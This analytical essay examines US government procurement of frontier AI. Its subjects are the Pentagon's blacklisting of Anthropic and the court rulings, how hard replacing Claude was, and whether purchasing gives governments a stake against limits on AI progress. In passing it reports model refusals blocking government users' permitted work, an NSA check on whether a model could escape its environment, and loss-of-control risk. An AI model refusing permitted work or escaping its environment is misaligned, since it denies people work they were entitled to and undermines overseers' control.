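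In March, Judge Rita Lin blocked the San Francisco designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. Anthropic's two prohibitions were old, and the government's own records contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The punishment came the day after Amodei's statement. Lin also found that the government had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, and that the company did not fit the 2010 law's definition, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system.

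The technical evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was one-sided. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that once it has delivered a model to a classified system, it cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change anything, it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before use. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and relied instead on a loss of trust. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

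The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result, upholding the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The court had already refused to suspend the designation in April. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that, in that earlier decision, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against court interference in military supply during a conflict.

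Much of the case depended on how the court read the verbs in the 2018 law, which covers anyone who might "sabotage" a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, an industry association that supported Anthropic in court, explains the majority's reading. Anthropic argued that the law requires hostile intent, but the majority held that "manipulate" can mean to operate or control something skilfully, and "deny" can mean to decline to allow something. A supplier's motives would then be irrelevant, and an openly stated restriction could count as a supply chain risk.

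*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also cited restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company wanted more AI regulation. They also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

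Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a supply chain risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Her objection seems strong, because software suppliers routinely restrict how customers may use their products. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat.

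The two rulings conflict less on the facts than the results suggest. Lin asked mainly what Anthropic could do to a model after delivery, and the answer was nothing. The D.C. Circuit, as the law firm Jones Walker noted, asked in its April order how Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" they reached the Pentagon. A company can train a model to refuse certain requests, and those refusals remain after delivery. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into this problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it.

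At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The models that replaced Claude are black boxes too, so this worry gives the Pentagon a reason to test every model it buys, but no reason to prefer OpenAI or xAI.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases. For now the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic stands, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban. Civilian agencies can buy Claude again through GSA.

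### How hard it was to replace Claude

Most civilian agencies dropped Claude within days. GSA suspended it from its shared AI service on the day of Trump's order, and the government's personnel office blocked it immediately. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On 2 March the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that officials did not yet know what relied on it. These agencies were obeying a presidential order, so their speed shows that they could manage without Claude, but not that they lost nothing by dropping it.

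The military took much longer. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Maven, Palantir's software for combining battlefield intelligence, had moved months earlier.

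Replacing one supplier in the most demanding setting took more than half a year. The 90% figure is a spoken estimate from an official who was defending the decision, and it is unclear whether it refers to systems, users or tasks. The timing is also hard to interpret, because Lin's March order suspended some of the pressure to leave Anthropic, though it left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, and because rivals had to get their own models onto classified networks. A planned migration might have gone faster, or it might have taken years without a deadline.

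Michael said that the change had "been great". He told reporters that soldiers using Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. But the trade groups told Lin that the measures had badly disrupted their members' workflows and forced some to re-engineer products sold to the government. One company with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The Pentagon's own account would therefore omit some of the disruption, which fell on firms that had no part in the dispute.

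The table applies the four measures to Anthropic and to frontier models as a class.

| Measure | Losing Anthropic | Losing all frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Time to switch | Days in many civilian agencies, over six months on classified networks | Unknown, since no large agency has tried |
| Work affected | Some classified analysis, plus contractors' products | Potentially the daily work of half a million people at the Pentagon, much of it routine |
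| Substitutes | Several models of similar quality | Staff, older software and weaker models |
| Legal cost of leaving | Low | Low for each contract |

Michael concluded that the Pentagon should never again rely on one model. He called its earlier reliance on one a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", and the department now uses several models across its networks. He focused less on disputes or outages than on what would have happened if the single model "hadn't kept up with the frontier", in an industry where the leader changes every month. Having several suppliers gives the Pentagon a better chance of having whichever model is best at the time.

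This policy of using several suppliers makes the buyer less dependent on each company, but not on frontier AI as a whole. It may even increase that broader dependence, because an official who hesitated to build an important process around Claude, for fear of losing it, can now build it around whichever model is available and switch models later. Having several suppliers protects the buyer if one fails, but it wouldn't help if a treaty bound them all.

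A buyer can depend on one company for as long as that company is clearly ahead. The government could replace Claude because OpenAI, Google and xAI had models of roughly the same quality. But when Anthropic offered Mythos, a model with unusual cyber abilities, parts of the government wanted it despite the blacklisting.

It is harder to tell how much the government depends on frontier models in general. The Pentagon replaced Claude with ChatGPT and Grok rather than with analysts or older software, but that doesn't show it couldn't have managed without a frontier model. The six-month phase-out is stronger evidence of dependence, because for at least part of that time officials preferred keeping a supplier they had denounced to leaving a gap in their classified systems.

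Ordinary offices seem less dependent on AI. One official told Vincent anonymously that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. GenAI.mil had no access to the official's inbox, and the official could not build agents on it. Another official refused to look at staff work that had not gone through AI at least once, to force people to learn, which wouldn't usually be necessary if they could not do without it. Both accounts suggest that unclassified users would find losing AI inconvenient, though this could change quickly once agents work inside their mail and files.

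The second premise therefore holds for some classified military work and is weak for most of the government. Even where it holds, a supplier may not be able to cut the Pentagon off overnight. Anthropic could not shut down a model it had delivered to a classified system, so the military could physically have kept running it, whatever the contract allowed. In that setting, the supplier mainly controls whether the military gets the next model. A supplier can more easily cut off services that run on its own computers.

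### Purchasing power as a way to regulate AI

A buyer that can easily switch suppliers has bargaining power, and some people hope that governments will use it to make AI safer. David Rubenstein, a law professor, argued in *Acquiring Ethical AI* (2021) that procurement law could be used to screen the AI that agencies use and push the wider market towards better products. The Biden administration took a similar approach in 2024, when the White House budget office told agencies to write risk-management requirements into their AI contracts. The Trump administration replaced those instructions in April 2025.

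Using government purchases to impose safety requirements is attractive because it needs no new legislation. An agency could refuse to buy from any company that does not allow outside testing or report dangerous incidents. Frontier companies sell the same few models to everyone, so changes made for the government could also benefit private users. Similarly, in 1993 President Clinton ordered agencies to buy office computers that met the Energy Star standard for low power use, and manufacturers found it simpler to meet the standard across their product lines than to build a separate range for the government.

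But AI suppliers can more easily build a separate version for the government. Claude Gov, for example, had different safeguards from the commercial Claude. Conditions on how a company trains and tests all its models would also affect other customers, but conditions on only the government's version might not.

The government has leverage over its suppliers even though it provides only a small share of their revenue, because other customers may follow its lead. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation.

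In this case, though, the Pentagon used its leverage to remove safety restrictions. The supplier wanted to keep two limits on use, and the Pentagon threatened it until the supplier dropped them or left. The "any lawful use" clause extended the same demand to every other AI supplier. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes this as a shift from a coherent published strategy on rights in AI systems to one that relied on threats and punishment. The White House has also used purchasing to shape models. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality".

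A buyer can use its purchasing power to enforce whatever it wants. Anthropic was more cautious than the Pentagon, whereas advocates of safety through procurement often have in mind a government that is more cautious than its suppliers.

The Pentagon had a serious reason for its demand. In a democracy, elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide how the armed forces operate, within laws that the legislature passes and the courts enforce. If a company can forbid a lawful use, an unelected executive has a veto over part of national defence. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking such a veto. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the Pentagon's position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objected to a "mission-critical" supplier keeping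 control over lawful military uses. Thayer also wrote the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon listed on the appeals court's docket.

Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the military could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its prohibitions. Anthropic probably meant this as a concession, but a commander in the middle of an attack would not want to depend on a phone call to the company. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

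Anthropic's two prohibitions existed only in the contract. They could not have stopped an operation, because the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military used Claude. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. Michael replied that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei had already assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Refusals built into the model are a more realistic danger, and the Pentagon can test for them.

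The meaning of "lawful" is also less settled than it sounds, because the executive branch interprets the law for its own operations, often in secret. Anthropic argued that the law on surveillance had fallen behind the technology. On balance, the Pentagon seems right that a supplier should not have the final say on military operations, and it was entitled to insist on its clause and buy elsewhere if the supplier refused. That does not justify punishing contractors for using Claude in unrelated business. Even the majority in Washington upheld only a designation under the 2018 law.

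Both prohibitions concerned use, so the dispute provides little evidence of how the Pentagon regards limits on capability growth. It could still affect the debate over those limits through the suppliers. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the risks of AI. If they are right, purchases could weaken the case for limits even if no official comes to depend on a model, because companies that want government business would keep quiet. But in September, while the D.C. Circuit was still considering the case, Amodei published his call for a slowdown.

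## A stake in having AI and a stake in better AI

The slowdown that Amodei called for in September 2026 would have delayed the Pentagon's next models but left it with the ones it already had. A government that depends on AI has an obvious reason to object to losing its models, but it is less obvious why it should object to waiting longer for new ones. Premise 3 of the argument, that dependence gives a buyer a stake in growth, requires it to object to the delay as well.

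A more extreme slowdown makes it easier to see what a government customer would lose. Suppose every developer in the world stopped making more capable models on the same day, and inspectors could confirm that nobody was cheating. Companies would keep selling the models they had, and customers would keep finding new uses for them.

### What a freeze would cost a buyer

Whether buying frontier AI leads a government to oppose limits on AI progress depends on whether it wants to keep its access to AI, have AI that it can control and rely on, stay ahead of its rivals, or have better models for their own sake.

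The dependence that the Anthropic dispute exposed was mostly on access to AI. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), writes in CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the United States is among the largest customers of a technology it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". That is a good reason to fear a ban on AI or a quarrel with a supplier, but under a freeze on AI progress, the half a million people at the Pentagon who use AI almost daily would still have the same tools. The main danger to them is indirect, because investors have financed the frontier companies in the hope of better models, and some of those companies might fail if that hope disappeared.

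A badly written restriction could still cut off access by accident. In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, including its own employees, away from its most powerful models. Anthropic said it could comply only by suspending the models for every customer, according to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. IANS Research's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) reported that the NSA lost access to Mythos as a result. The order was an export control, not a limit on capability growth, but an official who lived through it might reasonably worry about the side effects of any treaty.

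A freeze would mostly help governments that want AI they can control and rely on. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told national security agencies in June to ensure that no company can disable or materially alter an AI system they depend on without the government's approval. A freeze wouldn't make that harder, and it would give testers time to learn a model's faults before its successor arrived. But it might also make some of today's faults permanent. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. If fixing that requires a more capable model, a freeze would prevent the fix, and a strict treaty might also restrict the further training that could make an old model more dependable.

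An interest in staying ahead is harder to assess because a freeze preserves whatever gap exists when it starts. A leading government should favor a freeze if its rivals are catching up, but not if it is pulling away. Its position therefore depends on a forecast about its rivals' AI industries, and that forecast has little to do with how much AI the government itself uses.

A limit on AI progress necessarily harms only the interest in absolute improvement, and the size of the loss depends on what the buyer does with AI. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reported examples that the Pentagon's data office gave in April 2026 of how Gemini had helped its staff. Someone at Navy Recruiting Command built a database in three months instead of several years, and a laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency drafted statements of work in hours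 instead of weeks. Those gains came from existing models, so a freeze would not reverse them.

The Pentagon could also get much more out of the models it already has. By September, fewer than six in ten of its people had ever opened GenAI.mil. Vincent reported that the anonymous official who worked twelve times faster at home blamed missing connections, including GenAI.mil's lack of API access (a way for other software to call the model). If that diagnosis is right, adding those connections would close much of the gap without any new model.

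| Interest | Effect of a verified freeze that binds everyone | Would a government have this interest if it bought no AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping access | Little harm, unless suppliers fail | No |
| Control and reliability | Mostly helpful, though some faults may persist | Hardly |
| Staying ahead of rivals | Good for a leader whose lead is shrinking, bad for one whose lead is growing | Yes |
| Absolute improvement | Harmful | Partly, through hopes for the economy and science |

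The last column is awkward for the argument. The interests that purchases create most directly are the ones that a freeze would harm least.

A buyer content with today's capability still gains from progress, because progress makes that capability cheaper. Suppose an agency of 1,000 people pays $1 million a year for heavy use of metered AI. If the price of that quality of work halved every year (an invented rate), the agency would pay $250,000 a year for the same work after two years. It would have a reason to dislike a limit that stopped the price from falling, even if it never wanted a better model.

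How much a limit on AI would hurt a government buyer depends on how it is drafted. A cap on training compute would still let engineers build cheaper chips and run old models more efficiently. A ban on research into better methods would hurt the buyer more because it would also block efficiency gains, since a method that produces the same answer with less computing can often produce a better answer with the same amount. The Pentagon's AI office has already complained of a shortage of computing power, so such a ban would affect it more than most customers. This need for efficiency is probably the most direct way ordinary purchases give governments a stake in AI progress, though a treaty could still allow most efficiency gains.

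### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

The best evidence that a buyer wants AI progress itself is the AI strategy that Hegseth sent to the Pentagon's senior leaders on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He wanted an "AI-first" force and set up seven "pace-setting projects" to show how such a force would work. They range from office agents to AI that helps commanders run a battle, including the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Each project has one accountable leader who must demonstrate progress every month.

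In one passage, headed "AI Model Parity", Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon could not work with models that were "months or years old". He told CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, to arrange deliveries with suppliers so that it could deploy the latest models "within 30 days of public release", and he made this a primary criterion for future purchases. The target was ambitious. Microsoft had needed 18 months to bring OpenAI's GPT-4 to the government's top-secret cloud, as Carchidi points out in Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy*.

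The law firm Holland & Knight advised contractors in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* that the Pentagon might now choose suppliers partly on how often they update their products. It also saw a conflict between the Pentagon's new terms and the safety guardrails of ordinary commercial AI. Hegseth ordered programme managers to build systems from replaceable parts so that they could swap components as fast as the commercial market moved. A new board would meet monthly to waive any internal requirement that slowed adoption, unless a statute imposed it.

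Safety researchers most readily noticed the sentence "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Alignment here means getting a model to act as its developers and users intend. Hegseth was writing about how fast the Pentagon should deploy AI, not how fast companies should develop new models, and in the next sentence he ordered CDAO to measure the speed of deployment. His ranking still gives some idea of how officials who accept it would judge a proposed limit, since they would put a low value on the safety that limit provided. But the danger of "not moving fast enough" exists only if others are moving, so a freeze that bound everyone would remove it.

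### Whether model parity needs better models

Read literally, the parity rule could still be met under a freeze. Hegseth asked for the Pentagon to get models within 30 days of their public release. If companies stopped releasing better models, the Pentagon would catch up with the public and stay caught up.

A freeze may be the easiest way for the Pentagon to meet its target of giving staff new models within 30 days of their commercial release. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached GenAI.mil eight weeks after commercial customers got it, nearly twice the permitted delay, and Google's head of public-sector sales presented this to Nextgov as an achievement. If a supplier releases a new model every 12 weeks and the Pentagon takes eight weeks to clear each one, staff have the newest model for only four weeks in every 12. Meeting the 30-day target would raise that to nearly eight. If releases came every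 eight weeks and clearance still took eight, each model would be superseded as soon as it was cleared. After a freeze, staff would have the newest model permanently once it was cleared.

Other suppliers missed the target by more. OpenAI and the Pentagon began preparing a military ChatGPT in February 2026, and staff could use it from 31 August. Vincent reported that it ran version 5.4 Terra, although OpenAI's latest was 5.6 Terra. This is a slightly unfair test of the rule, because bringing a new supplier onto the portal is harder than updating an old one. But the Pentagon used months-old models for much of the year in which its secretary had said it could not, and it praised the suppliers anyway. Either the criterion had not yet begun to affect contracts or officials cared about it less than the memorandum suggests.

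Michael also described the aim in relative terms, saying in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* that the Pentagon would "match the velocity of America's AI industry". The Pentagon could still meet that aim if the industry slowed down. When Michael later criticised reliance on a single model, he worried that the model might fall behind the frontier, a risk that exists only if the frontier keeps advancing. NSPM-11 likewise directs agencies to close the gap with publicly available models.

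But the literal reading leaves out Hegseth's stated reasons. He described military AI as a race that would last for the foreseeable future, driven by accelerating private innovation, and wanted the armed forces to "build on" their lead. Someone who thinks this way wants the newest model because an enemy may soon have something as good. A freeze on American companies alone would therefore defeat the rule's purpose without violating its wording. A freeze that also bound China would remove much of the reason for the rule, except for an official who expected America to keep extending its lead.

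The lead that Hegseth mentioned was in "integrating" AI, and a freeze on models would not stop competition over integration. Two armed forces with equally good models could still compete to connect them to better data and to train people to use them. Much of the memorandum is about this work. Hegseth told staff to imagine how they would have designed their procedures if *current* AI had existed then, which they could do with the models of January 2026.

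Some agencies want more than parity. Anthropic had restricted Mythos to a small group of vetted organisations, but the NSA was using it by April despite the blacklist, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). US Cyber Command intends to use the strongest models it can find and is building systems that could run even a Chinese open model if operators wanted one, its chief AI officer said in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). In June, Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) directed officials to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government up to 30 days with their most cyber-capable models before releasing them to other trusted partners. The government would then get these models before the public rather than a month after.

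These cases show that the government strongly wants the best existing model. They don't quite show that it wants models to keep improving, because the best existing model would still exist after a freeze. The parity rule's deadline also runs from public release, so a supplier that withholds a model on safety grounds doesn't break the rule. The government didn't press a company in any of these cases to release a model that the company thought unsafe.

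I find the pace-setting projects harder to explain away.

 

The pace-setting projects are stronger evidence of a stake in better AI, because a project can depend on a model that nobody has built yet. Carchidi notes that the Pentagon expects private AI research to keep advancing quickly and plans to follow it. If officials design a battle-management system on the assumption that the models of 2028 will be far more reliable than those of 2026, a freeze on AI progress would leave them with a system that doesn't work well enough to use. Purchases would then have given the Pentagon a stake in better AI. The share of its portfolio that depends on future models is unknown, partly because a classified annex covers some of the projects. Today's models are already good enough to be popular for the uses that officials have described in public, mainly paperwork and research.

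### What a buyer gains from a limit

Rapid improvement also has drawbacks for a large customer, and the first is the work of replacing models. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a former defence official calls preparing a frontier model for GenAI.mil "arduous". Engineers have to find computing power, keep track of each user's security conditions, assemble the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask of it. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, builds the environment while the NSA looks for ways attackers might break into it. OpenAI had expected to finish in early July and was about two months late.

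That was the work for one model on an unclassified network. Clearance for secret and top-secret data is "a much higher hurdle", according to Breaking Defense (2026). If three suppliers each released four models a year, the Pentagon would have 12 models a year to clear at every level of classification. Its users had also built more than 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by April. An agent that worked with the old model may behave differently with the new one, and spending an hour rechecking each agent would take roughly 50 working years every time the model changed. Most of those agents are probably trivial or abandoned, so the true figure would be much lower.

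The Pentagon has so far treated this as a problem of bureaucracy. Hegseth responded to slow approvals by waiving some of the requirements, and nobody in the department appears to have asked suppliers to release models less often. The easiest way to avoid the burden of replacement is to skip a version, as many companies do with office software. The parity rule forbids this, so the burden is partly self-imposed.

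Better models can also attack the buyer's own networks, and this has worried officials much more. At a hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the head of the NSA, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that in a test Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours" (quoted in The Next Web, 2026). Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release.

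His account is second-hand, and the test was a controlled exercise. Experts who spoke to IANS Research pointed out that an outsider would first have to get onto a classified network, which is very difficult, and that Mythos had needed expert guidance to find critical flaws. The need for guidance is less reassuring, because newer models tend to overcome such limitations. Small Wars Journal (2026) predicts constant low-level intrusion into the networks and logistics behind American military power rather than a single decisive attack.

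The government had already begun to respond to such models. The June order, which Trump signed nine days before the hearing, gave the Pentagon 30 days to prioritise the defence of its information systems. Mondaq, which republishes legal commentary, called the order a notable departure for an administration that had resisted anything likely to impede AI innovation, and attributed it to models that can find and exploit software flaws. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that every organisation that uses software needs to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months.

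A mutual freeze would help the defenders here. Existing models can find only so many flaws in a given piece of software, so if attackers never got a better model, engineers could gradually repair most of those flaws. While models keep improving, the defenders have to start again with each release. But the same threat gives a government a reason to want the next model as soon as possible, so it can find the flaws before an enemy does. The June order reflects both reactions. It provides for early access and review, and it states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

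Loss of control is the least certain harm and possibly the largest. The former official who spoke to Nextgov said that when the NSA tests a model's environment, it also checks whether the model could escape. A government that gives AI agents access to its networks is more exposed to such a failure than one that has bought nothing, and more capable agents could do more damage before anyone noticed. Its purchases therefore give it a reason to favour limits as well as to oppose them.

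### A simple model of the choice

A little algebra shows how these considerations combine. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Suppose that, without a limit, the buyer's own models improve by g over some period and a rival's improve by h. The buyer values each unit of absolute improvement at u and each unit of lead over the rival at w. K is the total cost and risk the buyer would avoid if progress stopped, including the work of replacement, the danger to its networks and the chance of losing control.

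Without a limit, the buyer gets ug + w(g − h) − K. Under a mutual limit, neither side improves and the buyer gets zero, so it gains from the limit if K exceeds ug + w(g − h). Under a unilateral limit, the buyer's side stops while the rival improves by h, leaving the buyer with −wh. The buyer prefers this to no limit only if K exceeds (u + w)g. The rival's progress does not affect this condition because it happens either way.

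Suppose that u = 1, w = 3, g = 10 and K = 12. If the rival improves more slowly, with h = 8, the buyer loses 10 from lower capability and 6 from a smaller lead under a mutual limit. The total is 16, which is more than 12, so the buyer refuses. If the rival improves just as fast, with h = 10, the buyer's lead would not have grown anyway, so it loses only 10 and accepts.

| Case | K | Cost of a mutual limit | Cost of a unilateral limit | Buyer accepts |
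|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival slower (h = 8) | 12 | 16 | 40 | Neither |
| Rival equally fast (h = 10) | 12 | 10 | 40 | Mutual only |
| Rival faster (h = 12) | 12 | 4 | 40 | Mutual only |
| Buyer indifferent to the lead (w = 0) | 12 | 10 | 10 | Either |
| Rival equally fast, u rises to 1.5 | 12 | 15 | 45 | Neither |
| Rival equally fast, u rises to 1.5 and K to 16 | 16 | 15 | 45 | Mutual only |

The buyer's answer changes with its forecast of the rival, even if its contracts and users stay the same. In this example, it switches when h passes about 9.3. A government's refusal of a unilateral limit therefore reveals very little about how it would respond to a mutual one, and its officials may not say which kind of limit they have in mind.

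Doubts about verification can also change the answer. Let p be the chance that the rival cheats undetected and improves at full speed while the buyer stands still. This adds wph to the buyer's expected loss from a mutual limit. With an equally fast rival, the added loss is 30p, and the buyer refuses the limit once p exceeds one in 15, or about 7%. Keeping p below that level would be hard, since inspectors may have to find hidden data centres. The calculation also favours the limit, because it assumes that the buyer avoids all of K even when the rival cheats.

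In these terms, premise 3 is that purchases raise u. They might, as agencies give AI harder work and notice what the current model can't do. With an equally fast rival, raising u from 1 to just over 1.2 is enough to turn acceptance into refusal, so even a modest effect could matter to a government that was close to undecided. But purchases also raise K, because a heavy user has more systems to re-test and more to lose if an agent misbehaves. The last two rows of the table show these two effects working in opposite directions. The Pentagon's record so far provides no way to measure which is larger.

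The weight on the lead, w, is different because there is evidence that it was high before the Pentagon used much frontier AI. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes Trump as saying in May 2026 that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". Hegseth had signed his memorandum four months earlier, only a month after GenAI.mil opened, when few offices could have come to depend on it. The memorandum was the Pentagon's third such strategy in four years, and the 2023 version, from the Biden administration, also urged rapid adoption of commercial frontier models, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy*. The Pentagon seems to have bought frontier AI because it already believed it was in a race. Dependence on AI came too late to have produced that belief, though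 it may since have strengthened it.

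## National security framing and who speaks for the state

The President, the White House staff and the State Department negotiate with other governments, and their positions hardly depend on how fast Gemini can draft a statement of work. The half a million people at the Pentagon who use AI almost daily don't take part in those negotiations, so premise 4 holds only if the needs of the offices that use AI reach the negotiators and change what they want.

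National security framing presents frontier models as assets on which a state's safety or military lead depends. It could give an agency that buys AI more influence over the state's position on limits. Diplomats can ignore an official's request for better software because it is a budget matter. But if the official persuades the White House that the country could lose a war without that software, a treaty that would delay it becomes a defence question.

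### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Political scientists call this kind of framing securitisation. In the standard account, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, someone with authority tells an audience that a threat endangers the survival of something it values, usually the state, and that ordinary procedures are too slow to meet it. If the audience accepts the claim, the speaker can break the normal rules, for example by keeping decisions secret or skipping a vote. Otherwise, the speaker has only attempted securitisation. The theory does not address whether the threat is real. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, because claims about survival leave little room for disagreement.

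Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum, which describes a race and provides for a board to waive internal requirements, looks like an attempt of this kind. His designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was an exceptional measure, and the courts were one audience for the claim used to justify it. The D.C. Circuit accepted that claim, but Judge Lin didn't.

If officials came to see frontier AI as a matter of national survival, they would probably refuse even to discuss a limit whose terms they might otherwise have negotiated. But the theory doesn't predict which threat they will believe in. The emergency measure is to build faster if they fear a rival's AI, but it may be to stop a company from releasing a model if they fear AI itself.

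### Two ways a buyer could shape policy

Paul Pierson's 1993 article *When Effect Becomes Cause* described policy feedback, the way policies change politics. Political scientists had mostly studied how politics produces policies. A policy gives some people money, jobs or services that they will organise to protect, and it changes what they expect of government. State pensions are the usual example. American retirees became a strong political group partly because they had a pension to defend.

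The staff who use frontier AI, the offices whose budgets depend on it and the contractors who build on it could form a similar group. But the pensioners' lobby took decades to form, and GenAI.mil is only a year old. Retirees have also fought hardest for benefits they already receive. AI users who behaved the same way would defend their access to existing models, which a freeze on progress would not take away.

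Graham Allison developed the theory of bureaucratic politics in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis. He treated a government's decision as the result of bargaining among officials who see the problem from their own offices, an idea often shortened to "where you stand depends on where you sit". On this account, a defence secretary whose department relied on AI would argue against a limit, and if he won, opposition to the limit would become national policy even without a large group of AI users in government. Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that presidents choose these officials and decide which of them to listen to, so the president's own beliefs usually explain more.

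The executive order of 2 June 2026, on early government access to new models, is a small test of these ideas. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump was due to sign a stronger draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The period of pre-release access requested from companies fell from 90 days in the draft to 30 in the signed order, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

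Agencies that wanted to test the models, or use them before anyone else, had reason to prefer the longer period, but they got the shorter one. If the report about Sacks is right, someone who no longer held the AI post influenced the President more than the agencies' interest did. That fits Krasner's view better than Allison's.

### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

President Biden had already stressed the security argument in his memorandum of October 2024, NSM-25, warning that strategic competitors could gain ground if agencies were slow to use AI. He told defence and intelligence officials to make AI easier to buy. He also gave a civilian institute in the Commerce Department the job of testing frontier models, with their developers' consent, and wanted the United States to help build international norms for safe development and responsible use. Those norms would not have capped progress. Still, the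 memorandum shows that a government can treat AI as vital to its security and also seek common rules with other states.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, put less emphasis on common rules. Its three pillars, as summarised in the White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11, are faster innovation, American AI infrastructure and leadership in AI diplomacy. Under the third, the administration told the State and Commerce departments to argue in international bodies for approaches that promote innovation, and criticised those bodies for burdensome regulation and Chinese influence. The administration thus took a diplomatic position against at least some limits, nine days after the Pentagon announced three of its four frontier agreements. Those purchases can hardly have produced that position. The plan did urge agencies to adopt AI, but its argument about international bodies concerned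 regulation and China.

NSPM-11, formally the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), came eleven months later, when the government had much more experience as a customer. Trump organised its policy under four pillars:

- **Adoption.** Agencies must make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security staff "without delay".
- **Adaptation.** They should adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and build their own where commercial products don't suit the mission.
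- **Assurance.** Systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The rule that no company may disable a system in use belongs to this pillar.
- **Accountability.** Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use, and agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance.

Trump gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers.

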